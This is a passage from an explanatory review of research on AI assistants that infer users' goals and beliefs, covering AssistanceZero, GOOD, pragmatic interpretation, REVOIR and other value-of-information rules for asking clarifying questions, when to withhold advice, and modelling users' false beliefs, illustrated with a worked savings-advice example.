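The assistant helped much more when prediction was separated from action. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement-learning method, in which one network had to learn both from the same noisy rewards, which also depended on the user's moves. A reasonable guess could still lose a point. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after extensive tuning, it built only 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero, which separates the two tasks. With AssistanceZero's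 help, a simulated user needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

The team also compared eight models of the user, and the results count against a simple use of Boltzmann rationality. Two of the models assumed that users pursue the goal directly, one of them using an approximation of the Boltzmann formula. Both predicted people's actions poorly and built too quickly, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real players. Models that imitated recordings of real players predicted individual actions much better but built too slowly, finishing at most 71% after twenty minutes, compared with 95% for people. A model that combined imitation with planning came closest to people overall. It was nearly as accurate as the imitation models and finished 91% in twenty minutes.

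Assistants trained with the two purely goal-driven models performed worst when the researchers tested them with other simulated users. The Boltzmann formula treats every departure from the best action as random, but real players have habits that a model can learn from recordings. These recordings came from only five people over 18 sessions, so learning those habits need not take much data, at least in a game with simple moves.

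Sixteen people then tried AssistanceZero. Each built the same house once for practice, then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They did not know which helper they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. Players were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections, since after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them. The study was small, but it is a stronger test than simulation because real users don't have to behave as the user model predicts. The task was also easy in one respect, because each player could see a complete blueprint of the house, so the goal was definite, fixed and fully known to the user.

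### Goals expressed in words

Someone shopping for a cake without a fixed plan may begin with "cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for twelve, and only later mention that it must contain no dairy. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) define a version of the assistance game in which the set of goals can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. Their system, GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"), keeps its hypotheses about what the user wants as lists of goals in ordinary language. This approach doesn't require every goal to be written down in advance or assume that the user's goal never changes.

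After each exchange, GOOD uses a language model to propose new lists of the user's goals and remove unlikely ones. The lists may include goals that the user has only implied. One version of GOOD then asks the model which list is most likely. Another shows the model pairs of lists and asks which better represents what the user wants. A list gains two points for each win and two against for each loss, with smaller adjustments for ties. GOOD turns the points into an estimated win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. It acts on a list only if the estimated rate is at least 85% and its variance is no more than 2%, and it can ask the user about lists that don't qualify. Three straight wins are enough for GOOD to act on a list, but a list with one loss needs eight wins.

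These win rates are not the probabilities that the savings calculation needs. After the user says "I want it to grow", a perfectly accurate judge would prefer the growth goal to the short-term goal in every comparison, because 7/9 is more than 2/9. The win rate for growth would climb towards 100% while the justified probability stayed at 0.78. If GOOD's thresholds governed the advice, the assistant would then recommend the fund. Pairwise comparisons can put goals in the right order, but they don't show how much likelier one goal is than another, which matters most when a wrong guess would do serious harm. GOOD also doesn't weigh how bad each mistake would be, although a designer could raise the thresholds for riskier tasks.

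Ma and colleagues tested the ranking method separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When they included the right answer among 20 candidates, the pairwise method always found it, while asking the model directly succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to propose the candidates itself, the pairwise method found the right answer only 33% of the time and had no clear advantage over the others. The difficulty in that test was thinking of the right goal, which a better ranking method cannot fix. For savings, a language model might suggest goals missing from the two-column table, such as paying off a debt. But if it fails to suggest the user's real goal, the comparisons will still select a wrong one, unless the model chooses the placeholder that GOOD keeps for "something else".

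In the full tests, which covered grocery shopping, household tasks and programming, at least one configuration of GOOD in each area did as well as or better than assistants that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, at a modest extra cost per round. This is fairly weak evidence of an advantage, because GOOD had seven configurations and each of the simpler assistants had one. Language models also played the users, from written profiles, and did most of the scoring. In a small check, human evaluators and the model generally ranked the competing methods in the same order, and their scores for actions or shopping carts correlated at 0.99 on some grocery tasks and 0.85 on some household tasks. Regardless of the scores, GOOD has the advantage that its hypotheses are in plain language, so a user could read them and point out a mistake, though Ma and colleagues leave tests of such corrections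 to future work.

### Users who know that the assistant is interpreting them

Basic inverse planning assumes that users act as they would alone. But people who know that an assistant is watching may choose their actions partly to show what they want. Researchers call such users pedagogic, and they call an assistant pragmatic if it interprets actions as deliberate signals. CLIPS is partly pragmatic, because it assumes that users' words summarise a plan meant for both the user and the assistant.

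*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (by Lazarski and Fisac) shows what a literal assistant can miss. A user and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and have stacked two so far. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The user places a block at the side. For the wide shape, this is the only correct move. For the tall shape, it is one of two equally good moves, so a user who never makes mistakes would choose it half the time. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is b, its posterior is

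b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape, the posterior is only one third, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the tall shape, even if the user wanted the wide one. Placing a block on top wouldn't help the user either, since that is also evidence for the tall shape. Whenever the prior for the wide shape is below one third, no move by the user will make the robot build it. A higher β doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that the user never makes mistakes. The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling, and it appears whenever the best actions for one goal are also among the best actions for another.

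A pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling by considering how a user would act if they expected a literal robot to respond. That literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose its own β is 1 and the prior for the wide shape is again 0.2. With a reward of +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one, the user's two moves have these expected values:

| User's goal | Place block at the side | Place block on top |
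|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A user who wants the tall shape now has a reason to place the block on top, because the robot is then less likely to go wrong. A side move therefore signals that the user wants the wide shape. As the user's β grows without limit, the pragmatic robot's posterior for the wide shape after a side move approaches 1. For less reliable users the posterior is lower, about 0.71 at β = 5 and 0.31 at β = 1.

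The paper proves that one round of this reasoning is enough to reach the best possible joint strategy under two conditions. Each goal must have its own signalling moves, shared with no other goal, and signalling must not reduce what the pair can achieve. The user and robot then do as well as they would if the robot had known the goal from the start. The proof applies in the limit where both choose perfectly, and the paper tests the method only on the block example, with no human participants.

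An objection from earlier research is that pragmatic assistants may be more sensitive to mistakes about whether the user intends to signal. Lazarski and Fisac reply that, even when the assumption is wrong, a pragmatic robot responds more to what the user does and so gives the user more control. The block example supports both points. Suppose that one user in five really wants the wide shape and that nobody makes task errors. The pair then builds the right shape this often:

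| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| User who does not signal | 80% | 60% |
| User who signals | 80% | 100% |

A user who understands the pragmatic robot can get it to build either shape. But among users who don't signal, half of those who want the tall shape place a block at the side, and the robot then builds the wide shape. Only a third of the users in this group who make the side move want the wide shape, but the robot's extra responsiveness has made it overconfident, so it is certain that they all do.

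The same problem can arise with savings. Suppose the user knows that the assistant will take silence about a deadline as evidence that there isn't one. Someone who needed the money within a year would then usually say so, and the probability of their saying only "I want it to grow" might fall from 0.6 to 0.1. The posterior for growth would rise to 0.95, making the fund worth about 8.2 and the account 3.1. The fund becomes the better recommendation once that probability falls below 0.42. But a user who doesn't realise that a share fund can lose a lot in a year has no reason to mention a deadline. If the assistant takes that user's silence to mean there is no deadline, it will recommend a fund that could seriously harm them.

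## When should an assistant ask, advise or stay silent?

An assistant that cannot tell whether a user has a deadline could ask. But questions take up the user's time, and some answers would not change the advice. People who hear too much advice may also stop listening. A Bayesian assistant chooses between asking, advising and staying silent by estimating what each is worth to the user, just as it does when choosing between a fund and an account.

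### The value of a question

The value of information is the expected gain in the quality of a decision from learning something before making it. For a question q, the assistant finds the best recommendation after each possible answer, averages the values of those recommendations, and subtracts the value of the best one it could make now:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

The sum is over the possible answers y, each maximum is over the recommendations a, and EU is expected utility. The assistant should ask the question when this gain exceeds the utility the user loses by reading and answering it.

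After the user says "I want it to grow", the probability of a long-term goal is 7/9 and the best immediate advice is the savings account, worth 3.44. Suppose the assistant can ask whether the user will need the money within a year, and the user answers correctly. It would then recommend the fund to long-term savers (worth 10 to them) and the account to the others (worth 5). The average is 7/9 × 10 + 2/9 × 5 = 8.89, so the value of the information is 49/9, or about 5.44. If being asked reduces the value to the user by 2, asking first is worth 6.89, twice as much as advising at once.

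Asking improves the outcome only when the answer changes the advice. With probability 7/9, the assistant learns that the goal is long-term and switches from the account to the fund, which gains 7. If the user needs the money soon, the assistant recommends the account, as it would have without asking.

The question is worth less when users' answers are unreliable. If users answer correctly 90% of the time, whatever their goal, it is worth 4.12, and at 80% it is worth 2.80. Below about 74% it is worth less than its cost of 2. Below 59% it is worth nothing, because even if the user answered "no, I won't need it", the fund would still be too risky to recommend.

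### Uncertainty that does not matter

Another common way to choose questions is by expected information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, whether or not that reduction matters to the decision. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Expected information gain is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after the answer. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* proposes choosing the clarifying question with the largest expected information gain.

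Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer either of two banking apps, and both offer the fund and the account. Asking which app the user prefers would remove one bit of uncertainty, while asking about the deadline would remove at most 0.76 bits, so an assistant that maximises information gain would ask about the app. But the answer would not change its recommendation, so the value of that information is zero.

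A designer could avoid this by leaving apps out of the list of hypotheses. But the designer would have to know in advance which details matter, and entropy would still not measure how much harm a mistake would do. The table shows this for the savings question, assuming a correct answer about the deadline.

| Probability of long-term growth | Entropy (bits) | Best advice without asking | Value of knowing the goal |
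|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.33 | Account | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | Account | 3.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | Account | 4.90 |
| 0.78 | 0.76 | Account | 5.44 |
| 0.83 | 0.65 | Either | 5.83 |
| 0.94 | 0.33 | Fund | 2.10 |

The user's remark raised the probability from 0.70 to 0.78. That reduced the assistant's uncertainty but made the question more valuable, because the answer became more likely to change the advice. The question is most valuable when the probability is about 0.83 (five sixths), where the fund and the account are equally good in expectation.

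The first and last rows have the same entropy because the assistant is 94% sure of one goal in each. If it is 94% sure that the user needs the money soon, a wrong guess reduces the benefit by 7 units. If it is 94% sure that the user wants growth, a wrong guess reduces the benefit by 35 units. Asking a question reduces the benefit by 2 units, which is worthwhile only in the second case, so no single confidence threshold gives the right decision in both.

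### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this calculation to assistants built on language models. They treat the conversation as an assistance game in which the user makes the first request, and in which the user's costs can include reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. Their method, REVOIR, needs no extra training. On each turn it works as follows:

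1. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants, in ordinary language. On later turns it can keep or drop earlier ones.
2. The model scores how well each hypothesis fits the conversation, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights.
3. The model drafts an answer to the request and scores it against each hypothesis. The weighted average is the expected reward for acting now.
4. The model also drafts several questions. For each one, it simulates the reply a user would give under each hypothesis, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average, minus the cost of reading and replying, is the value of asking.
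5. REVOIR asks the best question if that is worth more than acting. Otherwise it acts.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected reward after the answer (8.89 in the savings example), rather than the gain from asking (5.44). This doesn't change the decision, because REVOIR subtracts the penalty for asking from the expected reward and compares the result with the value of acting immediately.

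As in the off-switch game, free information cannot lower the expected reward if the assistant picks the best option from the same list before and after it gets the information. In REVOIR, the model writes a new answer each time instead of choosing from a fixed list. For that case, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a benefit only if the information is worth more than the quality the model might lose by drafting a poor answer.

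The weights also only roughly approximate probabilities. In the question-answering test described below, the model rated each hypothesis from 0 to 10, and REVOIR rescaled the ratings to add to one. If the model rated only how well the two savings goals explained "I want it to grow", it might give them 9 and 6, in line with the likelihoods used earlier. The weights would then be 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.78 and 0.22, because the ratings leave out the prior. The error is harmless here, since the question would still be worth 4.2.

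### Asking first or being corrected later

Earlier work on clarifying questions generally assumed that a conversation ends when the assistant answers. In practice, users can reply that the answer was not what they meant, so the assistant can learn from a wrong answer. REVOIR accounts for this by adding the expected value of a second attempt, minus a penalty for the correction, to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely hypothesis.

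In the savings example, suppose users can reject a recommendation before acting on it, and that doing so reduces their payoff by 2. If the assistant proposes the fund straight away, long-term savers accept it and get 10. Users who need the money soon object and get the account instead, for a payoff of 5 − 2 = 3. The average is 8.44, compared with 6.89 for asking first, because most users no longer have to answer anything.

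This works only if users recognise bad advice. A user who doesn't, and accepts the fund, ends up with −30. If more than about 21% of the users who need the money soon would accept it, asking first is better. REVOIR's test on ambiguous questions doesn't include this kind of harm, because it scores answers from 0 to 1, so a wrong answer can score no lower than 0.

### Results on ambiguous questions

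Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One instance of a language model played the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The assistant could ask up to ten questions. In one version of the test, the assistant's first answer ended the conversation, and in the other the user could correct the assistant up to five times.

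The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. ReAct is a standard prompting method in which the model reasons in words before each step and decides for itself whether to ask. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that uses information gain instead of expected answer quality. With entropy thresholding, the assistant keeps asking until the weights are concentrated enough. The results for REVOIR and REIGN use their smallest allowance for message length, and "clarifications" includes both questions and corrections.

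| Method | Questions (first answer final) | Score (first answer final) | Clarifications (corrections allowed) | Score (corrections allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.3 | 0.45 | 5.0 | 0.49 |
| Entropy thresholding | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| REIGN | 2.0 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
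| Model shown the right answer | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |

With this model, REVOIR saved effort more than it improved answers. ReAct's scores were as good or slightly better, but it needed about twice as many clarifications. A version of ReAct that drew 20 samples at each step and picked the best scored 0.56 when the first answer was final. That was higher than REVOIR scored at any setting, but it took more than three times as much text as REVOIR used at its most text-heavy setting. REVOIR comes out ahead of all the others in that version of the test if each clarification subtracts more than 0.008 from the score.

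REVOIR was also the only method that came to rely on corrections from users. When users could make corrections, it asked fewer questions at every message allowance, and the combined number of questions and corrections fell at every allowance except the smallest. Every other method that asked questions needed more clarifications in total.

REVOIR's advantage in quality was clearer with two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini. With both, it scored higher than every form of ReAct when the first answer was final. REIGN and entropy thresholding scored nearly as high, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

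More reasoning did not produce better decisions about when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and the model asked very few clarifying questions above the "low" level. Its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, and conclude that the models use the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether a question would help. These are all small models, so the strongest current systems may behave differently.

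One result went against the case for asking. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with more than minimal reasoning and no questions, scored higher than any method that could ask. It tended to give long answers covering several meanings of a question. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors in four versions. The scoring favoured this approach because it did not penalise length, but answering this way can be reasonable. The equivalent in the savings example is deferral, which after the user's remark is also worth 8.89, before any deduction for reading, if the user chooses correctly.

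### Results on household tasks

The second test used ADAPT, in which an assistant prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the breakfast satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask at any point. All the methods in the table used Llama-3.1-70B. Each cell gives the score for people whose profiles were in the training set, followed by the score for new people.

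| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% / 28.6% | 0 / 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% / 36.8% | 2.3 / 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% / 42.9% | 9.8 / 9.5 |
| Always ask | 52.1% / 50.8% | 22.2 / 22.4 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 51.5% / 49.5% | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% / 56.0% | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% / 65.5% | 0 / 0 |

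When its prompt included example profiles from the training set, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned method. It also asked about a fifth as many questions as that method. Without the examples, it satisfied about as many preferences as the assistant that always asked, but asked only about a tenth as many questions.

This result depended a great deal on how REVOIR represented its beliefs. The best version kept a separate probability for each possible preference, so it could doubt whether someone wanted butter while being sure that they drank tea. Another version, which compared six complete profiles, used the same rule for deciding when to ask, but without examples it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct. The rule therefore helps only if the assistant has a good set of hypotheses to apply it to.

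### Simulated users and inattentive ones

No real users took part in these conversations. In the question-answering test, a language model played the user, replying from a note of the intended meaning. Nine people read a sample of the transcripts and agreed with the simulated user about whether the final answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. But the simulated user had accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people judged unsatisfactory, so it may be too easily satisfied when an answer needs correcting. When people preferred one of two answers, their choice matched the automatic scores in 41 of 57 comparisons.

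Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive simulated user, who answered one in five clarifying questions with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's internal model of the user did not include such replies. REVOIR still scored highest with both Llama models when the first answer was final, and with the larger model when corrections were possible. With the smaller model and corrections, it came within 0.004 of REIGN's score while asking about half as many questions. The researchers also raised the share of dismissive replies to as much as 90% with the smaller model, and REVOIR's and REIGN's scores held up while ReAct's fell.

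A user's dismissive reply wastes time but doesn't mislead the assistant about their goal. A user who confidently says they won't need the money but later needs it would be a harder test.

REVOIR also evaluates only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful together. Suppose 80% of long-term savers and 40% of people who need their money soon would answer yes to some question. Before the user's remark, a yes would raise the probability of growth from 0.70 to 0.82, short of the 0.833 needed to recommend the fund, so the question would seem worthless. But two independent questions of this kind would be worth about 1.46 before subtracting the penalty for asking, because two yeses would raise the probability to 0.90.

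### Other rules for asking

Dong, Hu and colleagues proposed a similar method in *Value of Information* in January 2026, eight months before REVOIR. Their assistant asks a question only if the expected value of acting after the answer exceeds the value of acting now by more than a fixed penalty per question. It chooses from prepared questions with a limited set of answers, and it doesn't allow for later corrections. They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping.

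The assistant adjusted to the stakes as intended. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, and with the same cost per question, the assistant kept asking about symptoms for several rounds after a rule based on confidence had stopped. Overall it matched or beat the best of the other methods in 18 of 20 conditions, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned those methods to each task. They also varied the cost of questions for Gemini in the combined animal and diagnosis task:

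| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the assistant would have done better by never asking. With accurate probabilities, the rule should on average do at least as well as never asking, because the assistant asks only when it expects a net gain. The loss therefore suggests that the assistant overestimated how much it would learn from the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diagnoses, where errors in the calculation matter most.

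These methods need many calls to a language model for every decision. The rule tested in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) needs only one. Before each step, the model rates its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in its next action, which distinguishes a vague request from a difficult task. The assistant asks for clarification if the uncertainty about the request is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

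The experiments removed details from half of the tasks in a shopping test and a household test, then checked whether five language models asked for clarification on the right ones. The measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a model misses vague requests or questions clear ones. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence figure. But results varied widely, and on the shopping tasks GLM-4.7 scored 0.76 and GPT-5.1 only 0.15. Across all the tests, including ordinary tasks with nothing removed, the average success rate fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%. When models failed, they often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on which action to take.

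This rule also ignores how useful the user's answer would be. Its scale scores a request at 0.5 if the request leaves open at least one detail the user probably has a preference about. A request for savings advice leaves open both the deadline and the banking app, so either could trigger a question.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) instead measures disagreement between language models. Several models answer the same request, a program groups the answers by meaning, and high entropy across the groups suggests that the request is ambiguous. The program then picks the question whose simulated answer reduces this entropy most. Yang and colleagues train a single model on the results, so the compute-heavy comparison happens only once. But models can agree because they all make the same assumption. If every model took "I want it to grow" at face value and recommended the fund, the entropy would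 be zero. So another model checks whether the request lacks essential information, and a further model decides when this check and the entropy disagree.

KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that ask for help, used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask. Dong and colleagues list it among the methods that ask when uncertainty crosses a threshold. The designer sets a cut-off using past requests for which the right option is known. For a 90% guarantee, the cut-off must be low enough that the right option scored above it in about 90% of those requests. For a new request, the robot keeps every option that scores above the cut-off and asks if more than one remains. With a cut-off of 0.2, the assistant would keep both savings goals, which scored 0.78 and 0.22, and would ask.

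Conformal prediction's guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new requests resemble past ones. Value-of-information calculations have no such guarantee. But conformal prediction limits only how often the set leaves out the right option, not how much harm results. With the same cut-off, an assistant that was 94% sure that the user's goal was growth would keep only that goal and recommend the fund without asking, although the question would be worth more than the 2 deducted for asking it.

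### When to withhold advice

So far, asking a question has carried a fixed penalty and giving advice has carried none. For a person who uses an assistant every day, part of the harm from unnecessary advice comes later, when they start to ignore the assistant's advice. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models this effect. Its example is a driver who has parked in the same garage countless times, still gets collision warnings, and may come to ignore warnings that matter.

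In their model a user makes a series of decisions, each either right or wrong. In familiar situations the user always decides correctly alone, and in unfamiliar ones only 30% of the time. The assistant's advice is always right, but the user follows it only with a certain probability, which Steyvers and Mayer call engagement. Engagement changes after each decision:

- If the user would have decided correctly anyway, advice lowers engagement by 30%.
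- If advice prevents a mistake, or the user makes a mistake alone or after ignoring advice, engagement moves 30% of the way towards 1.
- If the user decides correctly without advice, engagement stays the same.

Five pieces of unnecessary advice are therefore enough to reduce a user's engagement from 1 (full engagement) to 0.17. If the user then faces an unfamiliar situation, advice raises their chance of a correct decision from 30% to only 42%. It could have raised that chance to 100% if they were still fully engaged.

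The assistant can see whether the situation is familiar and whether each decision was correct, but it can't observe how engaged the user is. It keeps a probability distribution over 20 possible levels of engagement and looks several steps ahead to find the choice that leads to the most correct decisions. It is rewarded only for correct decisions, so it doesn't need the separate penalty for interrupting the user that earlier designs required. Interrupting lowers the reward through the mistakes that follow when the user stops listening.

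In a simulated run of 100 decisions, this assistant stayed silent in familiar situations and the user decided correctly 91% of the time, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In further simulations that varied the settings, the advantage over constant advice was usually smaller. It was 3 percentage points at the standard settings and 6 when engagement changed more slowly, so that users took longer to start listening again. When users were right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, always advising was best because it prevented enough mistakes to justify the interruption.

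Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model on people, and some of its assumptions are generous. It assumes that users can tell what they would have done without advice, and that they listen more after making a mistake. It also assumes that the advice is never wrong, so it doesn't cover cases where the assistant should stay silent because it may have misjudged what the user wants.

The policy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. When users were right 90% of the time in familiar situations, the assistant advised on only about half of all decisions, so it let some avoidable mistakes happen to save the user's attention for harder cases. That is sensible if all mistakes are equally harmful. But if a familiar decision could cost the user as much as choosing the wrong savings product, the assistant would need to weigh that loss before staying silent.

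## How can an assistant take account of what a user believes?

A user's request depends on what they want and what they believe. If the belief is false, an assistant can do exactly as asked and still fail to help. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer whose Python program stops because it cannot find a package. The programmer concludes that the package is missing and asks an assistant to reinstall it. But the package is already on the computer, and the program is running in a Python environment (a self-contained set of packages) that lacks it. Repeating the installation doesn't fix the error, but switching to the environment that has the package does.

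The programmer obviously wants the program to run, so a better estimate of the goal would not help. The same request could also come from a sound plan, for example if the copy on the computer were damaged. To tell whether the plan is sound, the assistant has to consider what the programmer has seen and probably concluded from it. In this case it can also check which environment is active.

Such mismatches seem to be common. Ruan and colleagues examined records of real programmers working with coding assistants and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The assistants recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Mostly they followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification.

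### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Inverse planning can cover both unknowns if the assistant assigns probabilities to combinations of a goal θ and a belief b:

P(θ, b | e) ∝ P(e | θ, b) × P(θ, b)

The likelihood P(e | θ, b) is the probability that a user with goal θ who believes b would say or do e. The assistant uses b to help explain the user's request, but it predicts the consequences of a response from its own knowledge of the world, because what happens to the user's money depends on the facts.

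Suppose the user in the savings example asks, "Which share fund should I choose?" Some users know that a share fund can lose much of its value within a year, and others think it can't. For illustration, assume that half of users hold each belief, whatever their goal. Also assume that a user asks this question with probability 0.5 if a share fund seems to suit their goal, and 0.05 if it doesn't.

| Goal | User's belief about the fund | Prior | Likelihood of the question | Posterior |
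|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term growth | Can fall sharply in a year | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Long-term growth | Safe over a year | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Money needed within a year | Can fall sharply in a year | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Money needed within a year | Safe over a year | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.173 |

The probability that the user has a long-term goal is now 0.81, still below the five sixths needed to recommend the fund. On average, the fund is worth 2.4 and the account 3.4. An assistant that assumed every user understood the risk would put the probability at 0.96 and confidently recommend the fund, because it would treat the user's question as strong evidence of a long-term goal. But a false belief about the risk could explain the question just as well.

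The question fits three of the four combinations equally well, so hearing it again would not help the assistant tell them apart. It needs a situation in which the combinations lead to different behaviour. Zhang, Wu and Jokinen, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, give a simpler example in which preference competes with effort. Janice takes tea when the coffee is on a high shelf, which could mean that she prefers tea or that she dislikes climbing. The next day she uses a stool to reach the tea while the coffee is higher still, so both explanations remain possible. When both jars are within easy reach, she takes the coffee, which suggests that she had chosen tea to avoid the climb. They also showed ten people a series of routes taken by a robot and asked which of two charging stations it preferred. In five of the eight series, the early routes pointed to the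 wrong station. A Bayesian model's estimates followed people's fairly closely (R² = 0.78) but were more cautious.

Leaving the decision to the user doesn't solve the problem either, because the false belief makes this user's choice an unreliable guide to what is good for them. If the assistant lets everyone who asks for the fund have it, the average value is 2.4, the same as if it had recommended the fund. If the assistant first explains that the fund can lose much of its value in a year, and everyone then chooses correctly, the average rises to 0.81 × 10 + 0.19 × 5, or about 9.0. The assistant doesn't need to find out which of the four kinds of user it is talking to, because the same fact leads each of them to the right product.

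### Advice that the user can reject

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (by De Peuter and Kaski) applies this kind of joint inference to an assistant that only gives advice. The assistant has never seen the user tackle such a problem before (hence "zero-shot"), so it must learn the user's goal and biases while helping. These biases include false beliefs about the problem as well as limited knowledge and habits of thought. At each step the assistant suggests an action by asking, "have you considered doing this?"

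The user model has two stages. The user first thinks of an action a, choosing better ones more often, as in the Boltzmann formula. The user then compares it with the suggested action a′ and switches with probability

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ × (Q(a′) − Q(a))))

Here β₂ sets how reliably the user makes this comparison, and Q is the value each action appears to have to the user, who may be wrong about the problem. If β₂ is 1, a user has an 88% chance of accepting advice that looks 2 units better than their own idea. If a false belief makes the same advice look 2 units worse, the chance falls to 12%.

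In the savings example, the figure of 3.4 for recommending the account depends on users following the recommendation. But to someone who needs the money soon and thinks the fund is safe, the fund might seem worth 10 and the account 5. With β₂ at 1, fewer than 1% of these users would switch to the account. An assistant that ignored beliefs would take the refusal as a sign that the user was saving for the long term, whereas one that inferred them could see that it needed to supply the missing fact. De Peuter and Kaski say their framework allows for advice that includes information, but they tested only suggested actions.

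The assistant chooses its advice by simulating many possible sequences of suggestions and reactions. For each simulation, it samples a goal and a set of biases the user might have, according to its current probabilities. It predicts how a user with that goal and those biases would react, scores the result by that goal, and updates its estimate of how good each suggestion is. After each real step, it revises its probabilities based on what the user did. Because the simulations include later advice, a suggestion is rated higher if different kinds of user would react to it differently and the reaction would help the assistant give better advice afterwards.

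In one test, simulated users planned a day trip from 100 places of interest. About half of them had an anchoring bias, which meant they would not consider adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route. The assistant inferred whether each user had this bias and took it into account in its advice. Over 75 runs, from 18 interactions onwards, users who received this advice had significantly better trips than users who worked alone or had an assistant that learned their tastes and then planned the trip itself. From 11 interactions onwards, the assistant also did better than versions that assumed either that nobody had the bias or that everyone did.

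In the other test, simulated users decided how much of three products to make and tended to expect too much or too little demand. Over 20 runs of 50 steps, they averaged 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. The best of the assistants that learned the goal and then took over averaged 165.6, and an assistant that knew the true goal and made every decision averaged 187.6. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice in the day-trip test to users' ability to ignore bad suggestions, whereas the mistakes of an assistant that acts directly take effect at once. They acknowledge that this protection fails if a bias makes users accept bad advice, as a false belief that the fund is safe would. The simulated users also followed the same model that the assistant used, so the results show how much advice can help when that model is right.

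### Tracing mistakes to memory

A list of possible biases describes how a user goes wrong but doesn't explain where the false belief came from. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models one source of false beliefs, fading memory, using simulated users who choose well given what they remember. In the test task, a user looks into a room, sees an object such as a ball, and then walks along a corridor to whichever of two exits shows the same object. At every step, each memory of the object has a fixed probability of disappearing, called the forgetting rate here.

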